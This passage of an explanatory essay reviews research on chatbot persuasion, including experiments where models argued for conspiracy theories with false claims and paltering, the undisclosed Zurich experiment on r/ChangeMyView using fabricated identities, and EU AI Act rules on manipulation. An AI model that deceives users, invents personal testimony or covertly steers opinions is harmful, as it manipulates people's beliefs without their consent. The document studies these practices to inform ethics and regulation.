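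People's impressions of the chatbot gave them no warning. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and found both chatbots about equally unbiased. (A pooled analysis of all four experiments reports better overall ratings for the chatbot arguing against the theories.)

### What an instruction to be accurate changed

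In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This more than halved its effect when it argued for a theory but hardly reduced its effect when it argued against one.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o still argued for the theory but raised belief by only roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of its usual effect. Weaker arguments alone would therefore have lowered the effect from 11.9 points to 7.6, somewhat more than half of the total loss. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the conversations in which GPT-4o changed sides.

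The researchers recruited separate samples for the accurate and unrestricted versions rather than randomly assigning people to one, and the people who talked to the accurate version were about 11 years younger on average. But the researchers randomized the side within each experiment, so the advantage of 11.0 points over 4.6 comes from a fair comparison.

A developer can also build this restraint into a model. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as the other three models, but when prompted to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. On average, people who were supposed to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14.0 points less.

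Among the three models that usually complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. A larger share of false claims therefore did not guarantee more persuasion, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Corrections and public posts

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

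The conditions for this correction were nearly ideal. It came within minutes from a second chatbot that had access to every false claim, and it came with an admission that the first chatbot had been misleading. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would get none of this help. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the admission from that of the rebuttal.

In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Hearing the case for the theory raised the share who would post in its favour by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was clearly larger than chance. People may hesitate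 to publicly endorse a claim that could embarrass them, even if they privately find it more plausible. Nobody published their posts, so the experiment only measured intentions.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Inventing evidence is plainly deceptive. For less obvious cases, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish manipulation from persuasion in general terms. Manipulation usually relies on hidden techniques and often exploits psychological weaknesses. Persuasion is open about its aims, offers relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate it. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The legal researcher Théo Antunes, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly to mean convincing people through logical reasoning.

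Given this distinction, a rough test is whether the technique would still work if the user knew exactly what the chatbot was doing. Arguments against conspiracy theories mostly pass this test, since they worked nearly as well when researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds.

A chatbot can mislead people without making a false statement. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o's arguments for a theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 points when it was instructed to be accurate. They call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot might list every odd detail of an event and leave out the ordinary explanation for each.

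Lawyers and debaters select facts too, but their listeners know it. The players in Batista and Griffiths' number game went wrong because they mistook selected examples for a fair sample. A chatbot prevents that mistake if it announces that it will argue only one side, but the user still won't know what it left out. To prevent paltering, a prompt would therefore have to require the most important facts on the other side as well as accurate claims.

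Pretended warmth is harder to judge because courtesy is partly a convention. A chatbot that writes "I can see why the injuries weigh with you" is acknowledging an argument, and people can benefit from such wording even when they know a machine wrote it, as they did with Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot. But if the chatbot writes "I lost a friend to a speeding driver", it is inventing an event, and any sympathy the user feels would probably vanish if they knew.

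In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues sorted participants' explanations into categories, including one for complaints that the AI's arguments lacked a personal, emotional or experiential dimension. A developer might be tempted to fix this by inventing a past for the chatbot, but that would make the chatbot manipulative even if its other arguments were sound.

An overwhelming number of claims is the hardest case, because each claim may be a legitimate reason. In the experiment with the four newer models, the AI wrote an average of 2,580 words per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 9.6 minutes. That is about 270 words a minute, slightly faster than most adults read, which leaves no time to check a claim or type a reply. More claims give people more reasons but make each one harder to evaluate. In the "levers" study, prompting models for more facts also made them less accurate.

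The rough test fails here because a user who knows she is getting more claims than she can check still can't check them all. The Commission accepts that a technique can count as manipulative even if people notice it, as long as they can't resist its effect. A chatbot that offered three claims with sources and then waited would be less open to the objection, though it might also persuade fewer people.

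### Consent, context and framing

Some techniques that would be wrong in ordinary use are acceptable when the user has asked for them. *Antagonistic AI* proposes three conditions for designing hostile chatbots responsibly. Consent means users opt in after a thorough briefing and can stop at any time. Context means the chatbot suits the user's mood and circumstances, which may change from day to day. Framing means the user understands the purpose of the hostility, perhaps through a role or story that gives them some distance from it.

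The conditions came from a design workshop, the designers' own trials and earlier literature. Nobody has tested whether they prevent harm. Cai and colleagues suspect that being in control may produce some of the benefit, as it may in psychodrama, a therapy in which patients agree to have painful situations acted out. They also recommend that designers try the system on themselves first, pass on warnings from earlier users, let people adjust how antagonistic it is, and offer a debriefing.

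A debate tutor can meet all three conditions. Suppose a user has to defend a car ban in a competition and asks for an opponent. The tutor first explains that it will attack whichever side she takes and may leave out facts that help her. It asks whether she feels up to a blunt session today, since it could misjudge her mood from her messages. It attacks only her arguments, because she hasn't agreed to attacks on her identity. Afterwards it drops the role, lists the best points it withheld and flags any claims it could not support, so that she doesn't leave with beliefs she picked up from a practice opponent. If a teacher made the exercise compulsory, consent would be weaker, and students would need at least a choice of topic.

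A covert political chatbot cannot meet the condition of consent, because telling users about the hidden instruction would end the secrecy. The context is also wrong, since someone who wants help with a household budget hasn't come to argue about basic income. The framing is false because the chatbot presents itself as a neutral assistant. In the eight-week field experiment, the chatbot's political remarks barely changed opinions, but trying to persuade people covertly is wrong even when it has little effect. Unlike ordinary customers, the participants in that experiment had at least agreed to use a platform where they might encounter persuasive material.

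### The undisclosed experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The best-known dispute over consent concerns University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), reports that their accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best one, and the account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

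The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. For personalized replies, a model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned a delta, the forum's mark of a changed view.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
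|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human comments | 2.7% |

These figures cover only 478 posts, because the researchers excluded posts that users later deleted. If none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the AI's overall success rate would have been about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. But the human rate includes hasty comments, while every AI reply was the best of 16 drafts.

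The researchers defended the study partly by arguing that most persuasion experiments use paid participants who know they are being observed, so the results may not apply to ordinary discussions. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. The researchers also argued that the public needs to know how well such accounts work before malicious groups use them. "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks," they wrote, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

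The forum's moderators answered that its rules ban undisclosed AI and that its members had never agreed to take part. They also objected to the invented identities. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator recalls accounts that claimed to be a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault. The researchers' abstract doesn't mention these identities. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and that its chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". According to iAfrica, a university spokesperson acknowledged that the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible.

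Realism was some reason not to disclose that the accounts were run by AI. People argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, so disclosure would have changed what the experiment measured. But realism doesn't justify profiling people from their posting history, since personalized replies did about as well as generic ones. The forum's members had invited counterarguments, which is a kind of consent, but they had no reason to expect fabricated testimony about sexual assault.

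Less intrusive methods were also available. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Foote and colleagues had worked with the moderators of seven other Reddit communities and asked users before starting a conversation. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also call the Zurich experiment unethical, but they defend research conducted openly.

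### Is less polarization always better?

A chatbot can have people's consent and still change their beliefs for the worse. Less polarization, which researchers often count as a success, can be a bad outcome. Suppose a country is divided over whether a minority may vote, with supporters of equal rights at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and opponents at 0. A chatbot that moved everyone to 5 would eliminate attitude extremity, but former supporters of equality would now accept a restricted vote. A middle position may be a sensible compromise on a budget, but not on whether some people count as citizens. Walter's chatbot also argued for a middle position, which was to keep aid to Ukraine at its current level.

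Encouraging warmth raises a related problem, because it means encouraging the minority to feel kindly toward people who would take away its vote. Anger at injustice has also helped many equal rights movements organize. *Antagonistic AI* draws on the design scholar Carl DiSalvo, whose work builds on agonistic pluralism, the view that democracy consists of vigorous contest between competing ideals. On this view, a chatbot that soothes every conflict could weaken democracy.

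A defender of depolarization can reply that someone may keep answering 10 while coming to understand why others answer 0, and may need this understanding to change their minds. Reducing hostility could also lower the risk of violence, which minorities often have the most reason to fear. Correcting misconceptions doesn't require compromise. The Democrats in the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues could keep all their own policies and still learn that they had underestimated how much Republicans cared about the environment.

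This reply is weakest when people have an accurate view of their opponents. If the other side does want to deny them equal rights, learning more about their opponents may make them colder toward them. A developer could exempt such conflicts from depolarization, but would then have to decide which ones qualify. People on both sides of the abortion debate, for example, believe that basic rights are at stake. Accuracy and understanding are easier to defend as general aims than moderation or warmth, because they don't presuppose that the two sides are equally right.

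### What the EU AI Act and company policies cover

The EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. According to the European Commission, the ban applies only when four conditions are met. Someone must market or use the system, and it must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

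A chatbot that openly uses accurate information to argue against a car ban is persuading people lawfully. One that invents evidence against a vaccine could fall under the ban on manipulative AI if people were likely to avoid the vaccine and become seriously ill. Covert remarks about basic income are harder to classify. The secrecy suggests manipulation, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that a small shift in policy opinion caused significant harm. Other laws may still apply, including the EU's rules on political advertising.

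Under a separate duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend this to bots on social media. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. Riskier settings, such as AI companions or conversations with children, are likely to need reminders. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*.

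This duty generally covers what the chatbot is, not what it is trying to achieve. A clearly labelled AI assistant could meet it while following a hidden instruction to promote a policy. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings or negotiations, should also disclose whom they act for. Requiring disclosure of persuasive aims would close the gap left by hidden instructions, but judging by the warning in the conspiracy experiment, it might not make a chatbot much less persuasive.

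The disclosure duty does not cover systems that scientists develop and use solely for research, although research ethics and data protection law still apply. A repeat of the Zurich experiment inside the EU might therefore be exempt, depending on whether accounts built on commercial models count as research systems. The main protection for the forum's members would still be an ethics committee, as it was in 2025.

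Company policies are narrower than they may sound. OpenAI's promise about objectivity in its system messages covers only its own products, not chatbots that other businesses build on its models. The European Commission expects developers to exclude prohibited uses in their terms and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, with their default safety settings, argued for the theories in 88% to 97% of the conversations where the prompt told them to. Newer models may behave differently, but a policy against deception protects users only if the model or the company enforces it.
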